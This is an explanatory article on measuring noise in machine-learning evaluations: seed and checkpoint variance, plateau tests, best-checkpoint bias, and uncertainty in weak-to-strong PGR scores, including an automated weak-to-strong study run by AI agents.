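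Prediction noise alone can be very large on short tests. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) evaluated nine reasoning models with 20 seeds each and no retraining. They report standard deviations of 5 to 15 points, with the most variation on AIME'24 and AMC'23, two maths competitions with only 30 and 40 questions in the versions they used. The upper figures are probably ranges rather than standard deviations, because independent answers to 30 questions can't produce a standard deviation above 9.1 points. A range of 15 points could still reorder most rankings. On AIME'24, the gains reported for several recent training methods fell within the variation of the model they started from. Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend averaging at least ten evaluations, which would reduce a standard deviation of 9.1 points for one evaluation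 to 2.9 for the average.

Scores averaged over many answers vary much less between seeds. Gkountouras, Jukić and Titov (2026), in *Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation*, trained a model on its own majority answers and tested it by sampling 32 answers to each of 83 competition questions. The average score varied by 0.2 points across three evaluation seeds and by 0.3 points across three training seeds. The results still depended on which questions were in the test. A model trained with correct rewards scored 3.1 points higher on the same test, about ten times the seed variation, but the difference wasn't statistically significant when the researchers resampled the questions.

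### Measuring each source separately

An experiment can separate training seeds, test items and evaluation noise if it repeats all three. Reveron-Fonseca (2026), in *Memory or a Clock?*, did this with small reinforcement-learning agents that search a grid for a red ball. Two kinds of agent, one with memory and one without, each trained with the same 30 seeds. Every trained agent then played 64 test maps, with three re-evaluations on each map. The analysis splits each result into five parts:

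result = overall average + seed + map + (seed × map) + evaluation noise

The seed part is the variation that comes from some agents being better on all maps, and the map part is the variation that comes from some maps being harder for all agents. The seed × map part comes from agents doing unusually well or badly on particular maps. Evaluation noise is the variation between replays of the same map by the same agent. To find the seed variance, Reveron-Fonseca took the variance of the agents' average scores and subtracted the amount that the seed × map part and the noise would produce by themselves.

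With S seeds, M maps and R evaluations per map, the variance of an average score on those maps is

σ²(seed)/S + σ²(seed × map)/(SM) + σ²(noise)/(SMR)

For one agent without memory, evaluated once on 64 maps, the three terms were 0.00320, 0.00029 and 0.00205. Their sum corresponds to a standard deviation of 7.4 points. Evaluation noise made up 37% of this variance, compared with 16% for agents with memory and 25% for the gap between the two kinds. Most of the variation therefore came from real differences between trained agents, which more evaluations can't average out.

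The table shows how many seeds the comparison would need for an 80% chance of detecting a gap at the usual 5% significance level.

| True gap | Seeds, one evaluation per run | Seeds, three evaluations per run |
|---|---|---|
| 20 points | 3 | 3 |
| 10 points | 11 | 9 |
| 5 points | 43 | 36 |

By contrast, evaluation noise caused most of the variation (76%) in a yes/no measure of whether each run learned the task. The study counted a task as learned when two consecutive scores during training passed a threshold of at least 75%. Replaying the saved agents changed the result for 8 of the 30 agents with memory.

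Generalizing to new maps adds another variance term, σ²(map)/M, because the 64 maps may be unusually easy or hard. For agents without memory, this term alone gives a standard error of 3.8 points, regardless of the number of seeds. The agents had at most about 11,000 weights, so these proportions are weak evidence about language models. The same calculation works for any model whose developer can do the repeated runs.

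### Lucky seeds in image classification

Picard (2021), in *torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need*, trained a small network 10,000 times on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. Accuracy ranged from 89.01% to 90.83%, with a standard deviation of 0.23 points. In 500 longer runs, average accuracy stopped rising after about 25 epochs, and the spread didn't narrow after that either. The final standard deviation was 0.20 points. When pretrained networks were fine-tuned on the larger ImageNet collection, the standard deviation was about 0.1 points over 50 seeds. Picard concluded that some seeds are intrinsically better than others and that many published improvements might be due to a lucky seed.

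Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets*, tested whether runs that score well by chance also do better on new images. Jordan trained 60,000 networks on CIFAR-10 at each of four training lengths. After 64 epochs, accuracy on the 10,000 test images had a standard deviation of 0.149 points, and the best and worst runs differed by 1.4 points. Jordan then split the test set in half. The top quarter of runs on the first half were only 0.02 points better than average on the second, so a high score on one set of images barely predicted performance on others.

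The explanation is that a fully trained network's errors on different images are nearly independent. In one pair of images, 36.2% of runs classified the first correctly and 60.7% the second. If the two results were independent, both would be right in 21.97% of runs, and the actual figure was 21.83%. Each run is then like a series of coin flips, one per image, with a different bias for each. If a share εᵢ of the runs gets image i wrong, the variance of the test score is

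(1/n²) × Σ εᵢ(1 − εᵢ)

The coin-flip model predicts a standard deviation of 0.145 points, close to the observed 0.149. Under this model, every run would have the same accuracy on an unlimited supply of images, because the coin flips would average out. Apart from a correction factor of n/(n − 1), only the variance beyond the prediction indicates real differences between runs, and here it corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.033 points. After only four epochs, the predicted standard deviation was 0.22 points and the observed one was 0.56, so those networks did differ in quality, with a standard deviation of about 0.52 points.

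For yes/no tasks, Jordan derives an even simpler rule. If the runs differ negligibly in underlying accuracy, the variance in measured accuracy between seeds is roughly the error rate divided by 2n, where n is the number of test items. A student with 20% errors on 1,000 items would have a standard deviation of about 1.0 point between seeds. The rule assumes that the runs' votes are calibrated, so that if 30% of the runs answer yes to each of a group of items, the correct answer is yes for 30% of those items. Students that all learn the same systematic label errors would break this assumption, because they would agree on wrong answers.

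### Fine-tuned language models

The assumption that errors are independent fits some fine-tuned models poorly. Jordan fine-tuned two sizes of the language model BERT 1,000 times each to recognise paraphrases. The smaller model's test-set scores had a standard deviation of 0.80 points, but the estimated standard deviation of its underlying accuracy was only 0.21. For the larger model, the figures were 2.24 and 2.08, so nearly all of the variation came from differences in underlying accuracy. Underlying accuracy also varied more when the test images came from a different source than the training images. On ImageNet, its standard deviation was 0.034 points for ordinary photographs and 0.257 for sketches. It may also vary more between runs when a student model learns from labels on easy questions and is tested on hard ones.

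In recent language models, accuracy can vary only slightly between seeds or by many points. *GRAIN* (Bui, Yao and Wang, 2026) fine-tuned four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, using ten seeds each and LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, the standard deviations across seeds were between 0.35 and 0.74 points. On PubMedQA, which has questions about medical research, they were 0.52, 2.08, 9.94 and 19.0 points. The two models with the largest standard deviations each had at least one run that collapsed. Average accuracy is misleading in such cases because it mixes successful runs with failed ones.

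Bui and colleagues traced one failure in a smaller model, RoBERTa-large, which reached 84.47% accuracy on a yes/no task with one seed and 52.71% with another. They split each training batch into two random groups and compared the groups' gradients. The gradients opposed each other and left only a small net update in 43.2% of steps in the failed run, compared with 12.4% in the successful run.

The August 2026 study *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* retrained one LoRA configuration to reason in Greek with three different seeds. The scores were 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4%, with a standard deviation of 4.4 points. The uncertainty from the test items is ±3.4 points, which corresponds to a standard error of only about 1.7 points if it is a 95% interval.

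A new seed can also change many answers in the same way. The weakest run failed to give its answer in the requested form on 41% of the items, compared with 10% and 3% in the other two runs, and its logic score was about 20 points lower. In one comparison, a new seed reduced the share of true statements the model recognised from 84.7% to 17.3%, because the model answered "unknown" instead. Adding test items wouldn't average out this kind of change, because it affects hundreds of items at once.

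Three runs are too few to estimate the standard deviation between seeds precisely. The estimate is 4.4 points, with a 95% interval of 2.3 to 27.7. If the true value is 4.4, detecting the study's largest effect (6.3 points) with 90% probability would take about 11 seeds per method, and detecting an effect of 3.2 points would take about 40.

Other fine-tuning runs have been far more stable. In *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models* (2026), three seeds of a standard LoRA run scored between 52.0% and 52.2% on trivia questions. The same kind of interval puts their standard deviation at no more than about 0.7 points, so small samples alone don't explain the difference from the Greek study. The interval assumes the scores are normally distributed, though, and three ordinary runs can't rule out an occasional collapse. Four seeds of another training method in the paper scored between 66.5%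 and 69.9%.

The amount of training may explain some of the differences. In *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*, Khan and Misri (2026) fine-tuned a model that picks one of several listed options, using labels written by a language model. The standard deviation across seeds was 1.6 points with 20% of the data, 0.7 with half and 0.1 with all of it. Runs on less data also had fewer training steps, so the pattern resembles the difference between Jordan's short and long runs. The first two figures come from only two seeds each, and the seed apparently also determined which training examples were used.

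### Do noisier labels make runs vary more?

There is very little direct evidence. Khan and Misri trained on labels with up to 40% errors, but used only one seed for each noise level. Bui and colleagues found persistent variation between seeds in image classifiers trained on noisy labels, but the noise may not have caused it, since classifiers trained on clean labels vary too.

*A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (2023) proves that random label errors increase the variance of a fixed model's loss across examples. The theorem doesn't cover variation between training runs. The variation across examples still matters for testing, because it gives scores measured against noisy labels a larger sampling error. For a student with a true error of 5%, the standard error on 1,000 items is 0.7 points with correct test labels and 1.5 points when 30% of them are flipped at random.

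In theory, training on weak labels could either increase or decrease the variation between runs. Random label errors make batches differ more, which should make accuracy vary more from run to run. Systematic errors should reduce that variation because they push every student in the same direction, and students that copied their supervisor perfectly would all get the same score.

A direct test would train the same student many times on clean labels and many times on noisy ones. Detecting a doubled standard deviation with 80% probability would take about 18 runs in each condition, by a standard approximation. The experiment should keep the same label errors in every noisy run, or repeat the runs with several sets of errors. Otherwise, a larger spread could come from the changing errors rather than from less stable training.

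### Sharing test items and seeds

Two methods are easier to compare on the same test items, because a hard item tends to lower both scores and largely cancels in the difference:

Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B)

Suppose student A gets 800 of 1,000 items right and student B gets 820. If they took different tests, the two-point gap would have a standard error of 1.75 points. On the same test, only the items that just one student gets right affect the gap. If B gets 60 of those right and A gets the other 40, the standard error is 1.0 point, so the gap is two standard errors instead of 1.1.

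Averaging several answers per question reduces the noise further. On HumanEval, a programming test with 164 problems, Wang calculates that two models with about 50% accuracy must differ by 11 points to be distinguishable when each is scored separately on one answer per problem. Pairing or averaging alone reduces this to 8 points, and using both reduces it to between 2 and 4.

Comparing runs on the same test items doesn't remove the random variation from training. When Khan and Misri made 10% of the labels wrong at random, accuracy fell by 0.2 points, with a paired interval from a loss of 1.7 to a gain of 1.4. The interval would have been almost twice as wide without pairing, but it accounts only for the choice of test items, and a different seed could have changed either run's accuracy. In another of their experiments, extra training steps raised accuracy by 1.9 points, while two ordinary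 runs with the same amount of data differed by 2.3 points.

Training both methods with the same seeds is worthwhile where possible, but the benefit can be small. In Reveron-Fonseca's study, scores had a standard deviation of 8.7 points across seeds for one kind of agent and 8.2 for the other. If the two were unrelated, the gap between their scores would have a standard deviation of √(8.7² + 8.2²), or 12.0 points. The published interval for the average gap implies about the same figure, so sharing seeds removed almost none of the variation. This is unsurprising because the same seed can't give two different networks the same initial weights.

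Sharing a supervisor is likely to help more in weak-to-strong experiments. If two training methods use the same weak labels, an unusually good or bad set of labels affects both, and at least part of its effect cancels when the methods are compared. Testing whether the better method would also do better with other supervisors requires labels from several independently trained supervisors.

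## How can a plateau be told apart from checkpoint noise?

Training several seeds takes a lot of compute, so developers often judge a plateau from the last part of a single accuracy curve. The scores there vary because the weights keep changing, and this variation can hide a slow trend or look like one. To decide whether average accuracy has stopped changing, a developer needs to know how large the swings are and how long each lasts.

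### Four measures of variation

*Signal and Noise* compares four ways to measure the random variation in a benchmark score. The researchers trained ten language models that differed only in their initial weights and ten that differed only in the order of the training data. Each model had about a billion parameters.

- *Seed noise* is the standard deviation between runs with different initial weights. Each run's score is an average over its last checkpoints, which removes much of the checkpoint noise.
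- *Data-order noise* is the same quantity for runs with different data orders.
- *Total variation* is the average size of the change from one checkpoint to the next, minus the average net improvement per checkpoint.
- *Checkpoint-to-checkpoint noise* is the standard deviation of the last n checkpoints of one run. The paper usually divides it by their average score.

The last measure takes the least compute because it needs no extra training. Across benchmarks, it explained 82% of the differences in seed noise, 86% in data-order noise and 95% in total variation. A benchmark that fluctuates a lot within one run therefore usually varies a lot between runs too. However, the two amounts of variation may differ, and the comparison covers only pretraining. A fine-tuned student could vary much more between seeds than between its last checkpoints.

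Neither single-run measure can identify a plateau. The standard deviation ignores the order of the scores, so 20 scores that rise steadily by 3 points in total have a standard deviation of about 0.9, the same as if they were shuffled. Total variation is zero for a score that only rises, but it counts a fall twice, so a score that falls steadily by 5 points over 100 checkpoints has a total variation of 0.1 points per checkpoint. If a student peaks and then declines, this measure would count the decline as noise.

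The paper found that 20 checkpoints were enough to estimate the noise to within 20% on 34 of 39 benchmarks. This test was easier to pass because the 20 checkpoints came from the same 30 used to calculate the reference value. The standard deviation of 20 independent, normally distributed scores would fall within 20% of the true value only about 78% of the time.

### What averaging checkpoints gains

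*Signal and Noise* also measures how checkpoint noise affects the choice of training data. Developers often compare datasets on small models, then train a large model on the better one. *Decision accuracy* is the share of dataset pairs that the small and large models rank in the same order. The *signal* is the gap between the best and worst models' scores, divided by the average score. The signal-to-noise ratio is the signal divided by the relative checkpoint noise.

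Across 25 datasets, a benchmark's signal-to-noise ratio correlated at 0.79 with its decision accuracy, explaining about 63% of the variation in decision accuracy between benchmarks. Neither signal nor noise predicted decision accuracy by itself. A benchmark's scores can fluctuate a lot and still be useful if the models' scores are far enough apart.

Averaging the scores of the last five checkpoints raised decision accuracy from 68.9% to 71.3% on the average of 30 benchmarks. These figures use a continuous score based on the probability the model gives to the correct answer. With the benchmarks' usual scores, such as accuracy, decision accuracy rose from 62.2% to 77.3%. Individual benchmarks gained less. On the continuous score, changes for 16 knowledge benchmarks ranged from a loss of 0.9 points to a gain of 1.6.

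Relying on a single checkpoint can also reverse the result of an experiment. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) tested whether language models benefit from training on artificial data first. For one model with 500 million parameters, this initial training raised the score on a grammar test by 2.93 points at step 10,000 but lowered it by 0.28 points on average across six checkpoints.

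More test items don't always mean less checkpoint noise. One synthetic benchmark in *Signal and Noise* had over 30,000 questions but more checkpoint noise than a 300-question sample of an easy science test. A continuous score can help more. On grade-school maths, it raised the signal-to-noise ratio from 1.2 to 7.0. But the probability of the correct answer can keep changing while accuracy stays the same, so a trend in the continuous score doesn't prove a trend in accuracy.

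### Ten seeds at each of five sizes

van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, compared whole training curves across seeds. They studied language models of five sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters, with ten pretraining runs at each size and 154 checkpoints per run. The seed determined both the initial weights and the order of the data.

Accuracy was mostly consistent across seeds, but in two of the ten runs at the largest model size, accuracy dropped suddenly and training loss spiked. Their weight statistics had deviated from the usual pattern long before accuracy fell. At the smaller sizes, accuracy rose at first, then dropped somewhere between steps 10,000 and 100,000. A developer who stopped near step 10,000 would have had no sign of that drop. The researchers could use the weight statistics to predict how well a run of the largest model would finish, but only after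 at least 120,000 of its 143,000 steps.

Runs with similar accuracy often gave different answers. Agreement between seeds on individual questions leveled off at about 0.5, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Each run's agreement with its own final answers kept rising until training ended. Some of this late rise may come from the learning rate, which fell throughout most of the run. Changes in the models' internal representations roughly followed the same schedule.

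*Welfare, Improvability, and Variance* (Haupt, Hartenstein and colleagues, 2026) used the 410-million-parameter runs to measure how much results on individual test items vary between seeds. Items from HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, were among the most variable. Yet *Signal and Noise* found little checkpoint noise in HellaSwag's overall score, probably because changes on its many items largely cancel out.

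Nishida, Isonuma and Oda (2025), in *Instability in Downstream Task Performance During LLM Pretraining*, followed seven models with 150 million to 13 billion parameters and found that fluctuations in scores between checkpoints didn't consistently shrink with model size. Over the last 20% of the largest model's checkpoints, the standard deviation was 0.6 points for the overall score and between 0.5 and 2.9 points for eight task categories. Most scores were still improving in the long run, so persistent fluctuation doesn't mean that learning has finished.

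### Neighbouring checkpoints are not independent

A checkpoint starts from the weights of the one before it, so a student that is unusually accurate at one checkpoint is likely to be unusually accurate at the next. In the one-weight model, with learning rate η and curvature h, checkpoints k steps apart have a correlation of (1 − ηh)ᵏ. If h = 1, checkpoints 223 steps apart have a correlation of 0.8 when η = 0.001, but only about 0.1 when η = 0.01.

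Correlated scores contain less information about the average than the same number of independent ones. *A Framework for Initial Transient Detection and Statistical Assessment of Convergence* (2025), which concerns simulations of fluids, gives the equivalent number of independent values as

n / (1 + 2 Σ (1 − k/n) ρₖ)

where ρₖ is the correlation between values k places apart and the sum runs from k = 1 to n − 1. If the correlation between neighbours is c and shrinks by the same factor with each further place, then ρₖ = cᵏ, and for a long series the formula becomes

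n(1 − c) / (1 + c)

With a correlation of c = 0.8 between successive checkpoints, 20 checkpoints carry about as much information as 20 × 0.2 / 1.8 = 2.2 independent ones. This approximation works best for long series, and the full formula gives 2.8 for a series this short. Either way, saving checkpoints more often during the same stretch of training adds very little information.

Ignoring the correlation between successive measurements makes chance patterns look significant. *The Autocorrelation Blind Spot* (2026) gives an example from chatbot conversations, where successive turns resemble each other. A correlation of 0.15 over 200 pairs of turns has a p-value of 0.034 if the pairs are treated as independent, but 0.11 after correcting for the resemblance between turns.

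Smoothing a curve makes neighbouring points correlated. Two neighbouring five-checkpoint moving averages share four of their five scores, so they have a correlation of 0.8 even if the original scores are independent. A smoothed curve therefore drifts up and down in long waves that look like trends.

*Signal and Noise* assumes that checkpoints are independent when it calculates how many a developer needs. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *MaP*, defend the same assumption for pretraining by arguing that developers save checkpoints billions of tokens apart. In one of their experiments, checkpoints were 12.5 billion tokens apart, or roughly 750 steps at their batch size. In the one-weight example with η = 0.001, checkpoints that far apart would still have a correlation of about 0.47. The assumption may hold for their models, but whether it holds depends on the learning rate and the curvature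 as well as the distance, so a developer should check it on the actual curve.

### The bias from reporting the best checkpoint

The highest score in a run is usually partly luck. If 20 independent scores vary around the same average with a standard deviation of 1 point, the best of them should be about 1.9 points above that average. The expected gap is about 1.2 points for five scores and 2.4 for 80.

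Correlation reduces this bias because there are fewer separate chances of an extreme score. With a correlation of 0.8 between neighbours, the best of 20 scores is expected to be about 1.5 points above the average. The reduction is modest, even though the 20 scores estimate the average less precisely than three independent scores would. Correlation also makes a lucky peak more convincing, because neighbouring checkpoints tend to score high too.

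*From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) measured how much of the gain from choosing the best checkpoint carries over to other test items. In 75 fine-tuning runs, the researchers repeatedly split the test set in half, chose the checkpoint that was most accurate on one half, and compared it with the final checkpoint on both. The chosen checkpoint beat the final one by 1.33 points on the half used to choose it but by only 0.05 points on the other half.

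A developer can measure this bias for a particular run by varying the number of candidate checkpoints. *Checkpoint Selection and Evaluation in EEG Emotion Recognition* (2026) takes between 1 and 80 checkpoints from a fixed training run, chooses the one that scores best on one pool of data, and scores it on a second pool. It then repeats the process with the pools exchanged. Because each chosen checkpoint has the highest score on the pool used to select it, the average score on the selection pools can't be lower than the average on the other pool, and only the size of the gap is informative.

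Choosing a checkpoint by its score can still be sensible if nobody treats that score as an estimate of accuracy. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026) used a quick 19-item test to search for good checkpoints in two reinforcement-learning runs. The lowest score was 14, and each released model had the highest score in its run. If a model had a 90% chance of passing each item, its score would vary by about 1.3 items through luck alone. Both runs also had consecutive checkpoints that passed at least 18 items. This is better evidence than one isolated peak, though neighbouring checkpoints aren't independent.

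### Testing one accuracy curve

Suppose a student model trains on weak labels for 4,000 steps at a constant learning rate. The developer saves a checkpoint every 100 steps and tests each one on the same 2,000 correctly labelled items. Accuracy rises to about 74% by step 2,000 and then moves between 72% and 76%. The developer had decided in advance to call the curve flat if average accuracy changed by less than 0.2 percentage points per 1,000 steps.

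**Remaining slope.** A straight line fitted to the last 20 scores rises by 0.9 points per 1,000 steps, and the scores vary around it with a standard deviation of 1.0 point. If these deviations were independent, the slope would have a standard error of 0.39 and the rise would be statistically significant. But neighbouring deviations have a correlation of 0.6, which raises the standard error to about 0.66. The 95% interval then runs from roughly −0.4 to +2.2 points per 1,000 steps, so the data are compatible with a slight decline, a level line or a rapid rise.

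An interval that includes zero is therefore not evidence of a plateau. Wang and colleagues give an example using Kendall's tau, which is 1 if every later checkpoint scores higher than every earlier one and about 0 if there is no trend. For a one-billion-parameter model on a programming test, tau was 0.13, with an interval from −0.31 to 0.57. When they averaged the weights of five checkpoints at a time and allowed 16 attempts per problem, tau rose to 0.49, with a p-value of 0.009. Noise had apparently hidden the model's improvement. The second measurement also has problems, because success within 16 attempts can rise without any change in single-attempt accuracy, and successive weight averages can share checkpoints.

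A straight-line fit also misses a rise followed by an equal fall, so the developer should look at the deviations from the line. The developer should also repeat the test with a later starting point, because choosing the start by eye favours whichever stretch looks flattest.

With a correlation of 0.6, the 20 scores give about as much information about the average as five independent scores. The standard error of their 74.0% average is therefore 1/√5, or 0.45 points, and the 95% interval is about ±1.2 points. Individual checkpoints vary by about ±2 points. The choice of test items adds a sampling error of ±1.9 points, but this mostly shifts the whole curve up or down, so it affects the plateau's height more than its flatness. The interval around the average can't show whether the average is changing, because a slow trend would only widen it.

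The developer trains four more students on the same weak labels, each with a different random seed. The five runs now have slopes of +0.9, −0.6, +0.7, −0.3 and +0.3 points per 1,000 steps, which average +0.2. Because separate runs don't share the same random fluctuations, the ordinary standard error formula applies, and it gives an interval of −0.6 to +1.0. This suggests that the first run's steep rise was partly luck, but it still doesn't distinguish a plateau from a slow rise. The new runs also don't show how students of other supervisors would behave.

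Training for more steps helps more than adding checkpoints, because the standard error of a slope shrinks with the length of the stretch to the power 1.5. Continuing all five runs to step 12,000 makes the stretch five times as long and reduces each run's standard error to about 0.07. The interval for the average slope is then roughly ±0.09. If the average slope were +0.02, the interval would run from −0.07 to +0.11, inside the limits the developer set.

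The longer curve also allows a simpler estimate of the uncertainty. *SiZer for time series* (2007), a paper on separating trends from correlated noise, divides a series of n values into about √n groups. For 100 checkpoints, this gives ten groups of ten, and the ten group averages are treated as nearly independent. This avoids estimating the correlation between neighbouring checkpoints, since such estimates tend to be too low in short series.

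Longer training can't rule out a change after step 12,000, and it can cause a decline through memorisation.

**Lower learning rate.** The developer copies the student at step 12,000 and continues training one copy at the old learning rate and the other at a tenth of it. The second copy's scores should vary less, as in the one-weight model. If their average stays at 74%, the fluctuation was reducing accuracy only slightly. If the average rises in the second copy only, the old learning rate was limiting accuracy.

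This test gives little evidence about whether learning has finished, because the second copy also learns more slowly. The correlation between its neighbouring checkpoints rises from 0.6 to about 0.95, so its checkpoints need to be ten times as far apart to be as informative. The test also can't show whether wrong labels are responsible for the accuracy level, because that requires a comparison with a ceiling model.

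The table gives the interpretation of the possible results, with slopes averaged over seeds.

| Interval for the slope, in points per 1,000 steps | Behaviour of the scores | Interpretation | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entirely between −0.2 and +0.2 | Fluctuation is small, or shrinks at a lower learning rate without changing the average | Level plateau | Later changes, and the cause of the level |
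| Entirely between −0.2 and +0.2 | Swings stay equally large however long training continues | Persistent fluctuation around a level average | Whether a lower learning rate would raise the average |
| Entirely above +0.2 | Later groups of checkpoints have higher averages | Slow rise | Where the rise will end |
| Entirely below −0.2 | Later groups have lower averages | Decline | Whether the student is memorising labels or learning the supervisor's habits |
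| Extends beyond +0.2 or −0.2, but not entirely outside the limits | Any | Undecided | Whether there is a trend large enough to matter |

After the original 4,000 steps, the example belongs in the last row, even with five seeds. Placing it in one of the first two rows requires the longer runs.

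## When is a reported gain over the supervisor larger than the noise?

A student that levels off at 65% has gained five points over a supervisor that scored 60%. If each score has a standard error of 1 point and the errors are independent, the gain has a standard error of √(1² + 1²), or about 1.4 points, so the gain is about 3.5 standard errors above zero. Most weak-to-strong papers report such gains as PGR, the share of the gap between supervisor and ceiling that the student closes. PGR also depends on the ceiling model's score, and it magnifies noise when the gap is small.

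### Error propagation in PGR

Let P be the PGR and g the gap between the ceiling and the supervisor. One extra point for the student raises PGR by 1/g. One extra point for the supervisor lowers it by about (1 − P)/g, and one extra point for the ceiling lowers it by about P/g. If the standard errors of the three scores are σ_s, σ_w and σ_c (for student, supervisor and ceiling) and the errors are independent, the standard error of PGR is approximately

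√(σ_s² + (1 − P)²σ_w² + P²σ_c²) / g

With a ceiling of 70%, the student in the example has a PGR of 0.50. Its standard error is √(1 + 0.25 + 0.25)/10, or 0.12, which gives a 95% interval from 0.26 to 0.74.

Now suppose the ceiling is only 65% and the student reaches 62.5%. PGR is still 0.50, but the standard error doubles to 0.24 and the interval runs from 0.02 to 0.98. The student's 2.5-point lead over its supervisor is 1.8 standard errors, which is not significant at the 5% level. The PGR interval narrowly excludes zero only because the formula is approximate. Comparing the student's accuracy directly with the supervisor's is a better test of whether the student has gained anything.

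If the errors come from differences between training runs, repeating all three models with new seeds reduces them. The table assumes a standard deviation of 1 point between runs and a PGR of 0.50.

| Runs of each model | Standard error of PGR, 10-point gap | Standard error of PGR, 5-point gap |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.12 | 0.24 |
| 3 | 0.07 | 0.14 |
| 6 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| 24 | 0.025 | 0.05 |

Halving the gap quadruples the number of runs needed for the same precision. The student contributes two-thirds of the variance in this example, so extra runs of the student reduce the variance most. Averaging each model's accuracies first and computing a single PGR from the averages is also safer, because a PGR from one set of runs can be extreme if the measured gap is small.

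The formula may overstate the effect of chance variation in the supervisor's accuracy, because a better supervisor may also produce a better student. If the supervisor scores 61% instead of 60% and the student scores 65.5% instead of 65%, with the ceiling still at 70%, PGR remains 0.50. Training several supervisors, each with its own students, shows how much these effects cancel in practice.

A standard deviation of 1 point may be too low for fine-tuned language models. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, the variation between training runs was roughly twice the sampling error of ±3.4 points, or about ±6.8 points. If that is a 95% range, the standard deviation is about 3.5 points. If a student's accuracy varied this much, PGR would have a standard error of at least 0.35 over a 10-point gap, even if the developer knew the other two accuracies exactly.

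A gain measured with a single seed can also have the wrong sign. *Phantom Gains* (2026) ran two methods that train a model on its own answers, with three seeds each. The method based on majority votes changed accuracy by +4.0, −2.8 and −1.0 points. The average change was close to zero, but a researcher who ran only the first seed would have reported an improvement. The other method, STaR, gained 5.6 to 6.9 points with every seed.

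### When the gap is almost zero

*Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment* (Guo and Yang, 2024) tested ways to filter or reweight weak labels according to how consistently the supervisor answers. In one experiment on grade-school maths, the supervisor, Llama2-7B, scored 5.8% and the ceiling, Llama2-13B, scored 7.4%. With plain training on weak labels, the student scored 6.2%, for a PGR of 0.24. Filtering the labels raised accuracy to 6.5% and PGR to 0.43.

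The seemingly large improvement in PGR comes from a 0.3-point difference in accuracy, or about four of the 1,319 test questions. Sampling error alone gives each score a standard error of roughly 0.7 points. If the errors are independent, even the 1.6-point gap between supervisor and ceiling has a standard error of about 1 point, so it is uncertain whether there was a gap to recover.

With Mistral-7B as supervisor and Llama3-8B as student, the gap between the supervisor and the ceiling in maths was 1 point. Plain training left the student 2.4 points below its supervisor, a PGR of −2.43. Reweighting the labels raised the student's accuracy by 3.2 points and its PGR to +0.85. On an everyday reasoning test, Guo and Yang treated PGR as invalid because the ceiling (89.1%) was below the supervisor's score (89.4%).

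A task with a small gap can also dominate an average over several tasks. For the two Llama2 models, plain training gave PGRs of 0.21, 0.39, −2.25 and 0.24 on four datasets, with a mean of −0.35 and a median of 0.22. Burns and colleagues summarised their language tasks by the median, which limits the influence of such outliers but hides large failures.

### Sharing the test items

The three models are usually tested on the same items, so part of their sampling error cancels, as it does when two methods share a test. If an easy set of items raises all three scores equally, PGR doesn't change. When the three errors are equally large and each pair has a correlation of ρ, the variance of PGR is 1 − ρ times its value for independent errors. With ρ = 0.5, the standard error in the first example falls from 0.12 to 0.09.

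A developer can measure this effect by sampling test items at random with replacement and recomputing PGR from all three models' answers to that sample. The standard deviation of PGR over many such samples estimates its sampling error. *VANTAGE-Bench* uses this method, called the bootstrap, to compute item-level intervals for individual scores.

Testing the models on the same items removes only part of the error. Suppose the 1-point standard error of each score combines 0.8 points from the choice of items with 0.6 points from training. With one run of each model and a correlation of 0.5 between the item errors, PGR has a standard error of 0.10. Six runs of each model reduce it to about 0.08. Even unlimited runs would reduce it only to 0.07, because the remaining error comes from the choice of items and can be lowered only by adding more of them.

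In Reveron-Fonseca, estimating the gap between two kinds of agent to within 5 points took 21 seeds when the claim covered only the 64 maps in the test, but 178 seeds when it extended to new maps. Adding maps would therefore be more efficient than adding seeds for the broader claim.

### The automated weak-to-strong study

Anthropic's April 2026 study includes a gain far larger than ordinary seed noise and another too small to detect. Wen and colleagues used Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat as the supervisor and Qwen3-4B-Base as the student. The main task was to predict which of two chatbot replies people preferred. The training data and part of the test data came from HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3. The rest of the test data came from RM-Bench and RewardBench 2, to check whether a method also worked on different data.

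The human baseline, a PGR of 0.23, came from tuning four known approaches:

- training on all the weak labels;
- training only on the labels about which the supervisor was confident;
- drawing on the strong model's own untrained judgements;
- training the strong model to write critiques that help the supervisor.

Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then worked in parallel for a combined 800 hours over five days, at a cost of about $18,000. They proposed methods, trained models and shared findings. Their best PGR was 0.97.

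The two PGRs differ by 0.74. When two methods share a supervisor and a ceiling, the difference in their PGRs is the difference in student accuracy divided by the gap between supervisor and ceiling accuracy. The researchers describe this gap as substantial. If it were 10 points, the best students would differ by 7.4 points. If each student's accuracy came from a single run with a standard error of 1 point, the standard error of the difference would be only 1.4 points. Seed noise is therefore unlikely to explain the whole improvement. But this calculation doesn't account for selection, and the agents chose their best result after many attempts.

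Transfer to other tasks gives better evidence. The researchers took two methods discovered on chat preferences and used them to judge whether solutions to maths and coding problems were correct. They allowed new hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate) but did not change the methods. The best method worked on both tasks, with PGRs of 0.94 in maths and 0.47 in coding, and Anthropic notes that the coding result was still double the human baseline. The second method reached 0.75 in maths but made results worse in coding. Wen and colleagues attribute that failure to the method's reliance on the strong model's untrained judgements, which were much poorer for code.

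A seed that scored well on the chat test by luck should be no more likely than any other to score well on a maths test, so these results suggest that at least the first method was a real improvement. Some selection bias may remain if the researchers chose the new hyperparameters by their test scores. Two methods and two new tasks are also a small sample for predicting how often such discoveries transfer.

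The production trial used Claude Sonnet 4 and a dataset of preferences about helpfulness. Anthropic says the trial tested the agents' most effective method, but Wen and colleagues say it tested a different one, which had reached a PGR of 0.78 on the chat task. That method estimates how likely the supervisor is to mislabel each kind of example, then corrects the labels using this estimate and the strong model's own preference. The student trains on the corrected labels, and its predictions then help to correct them again.

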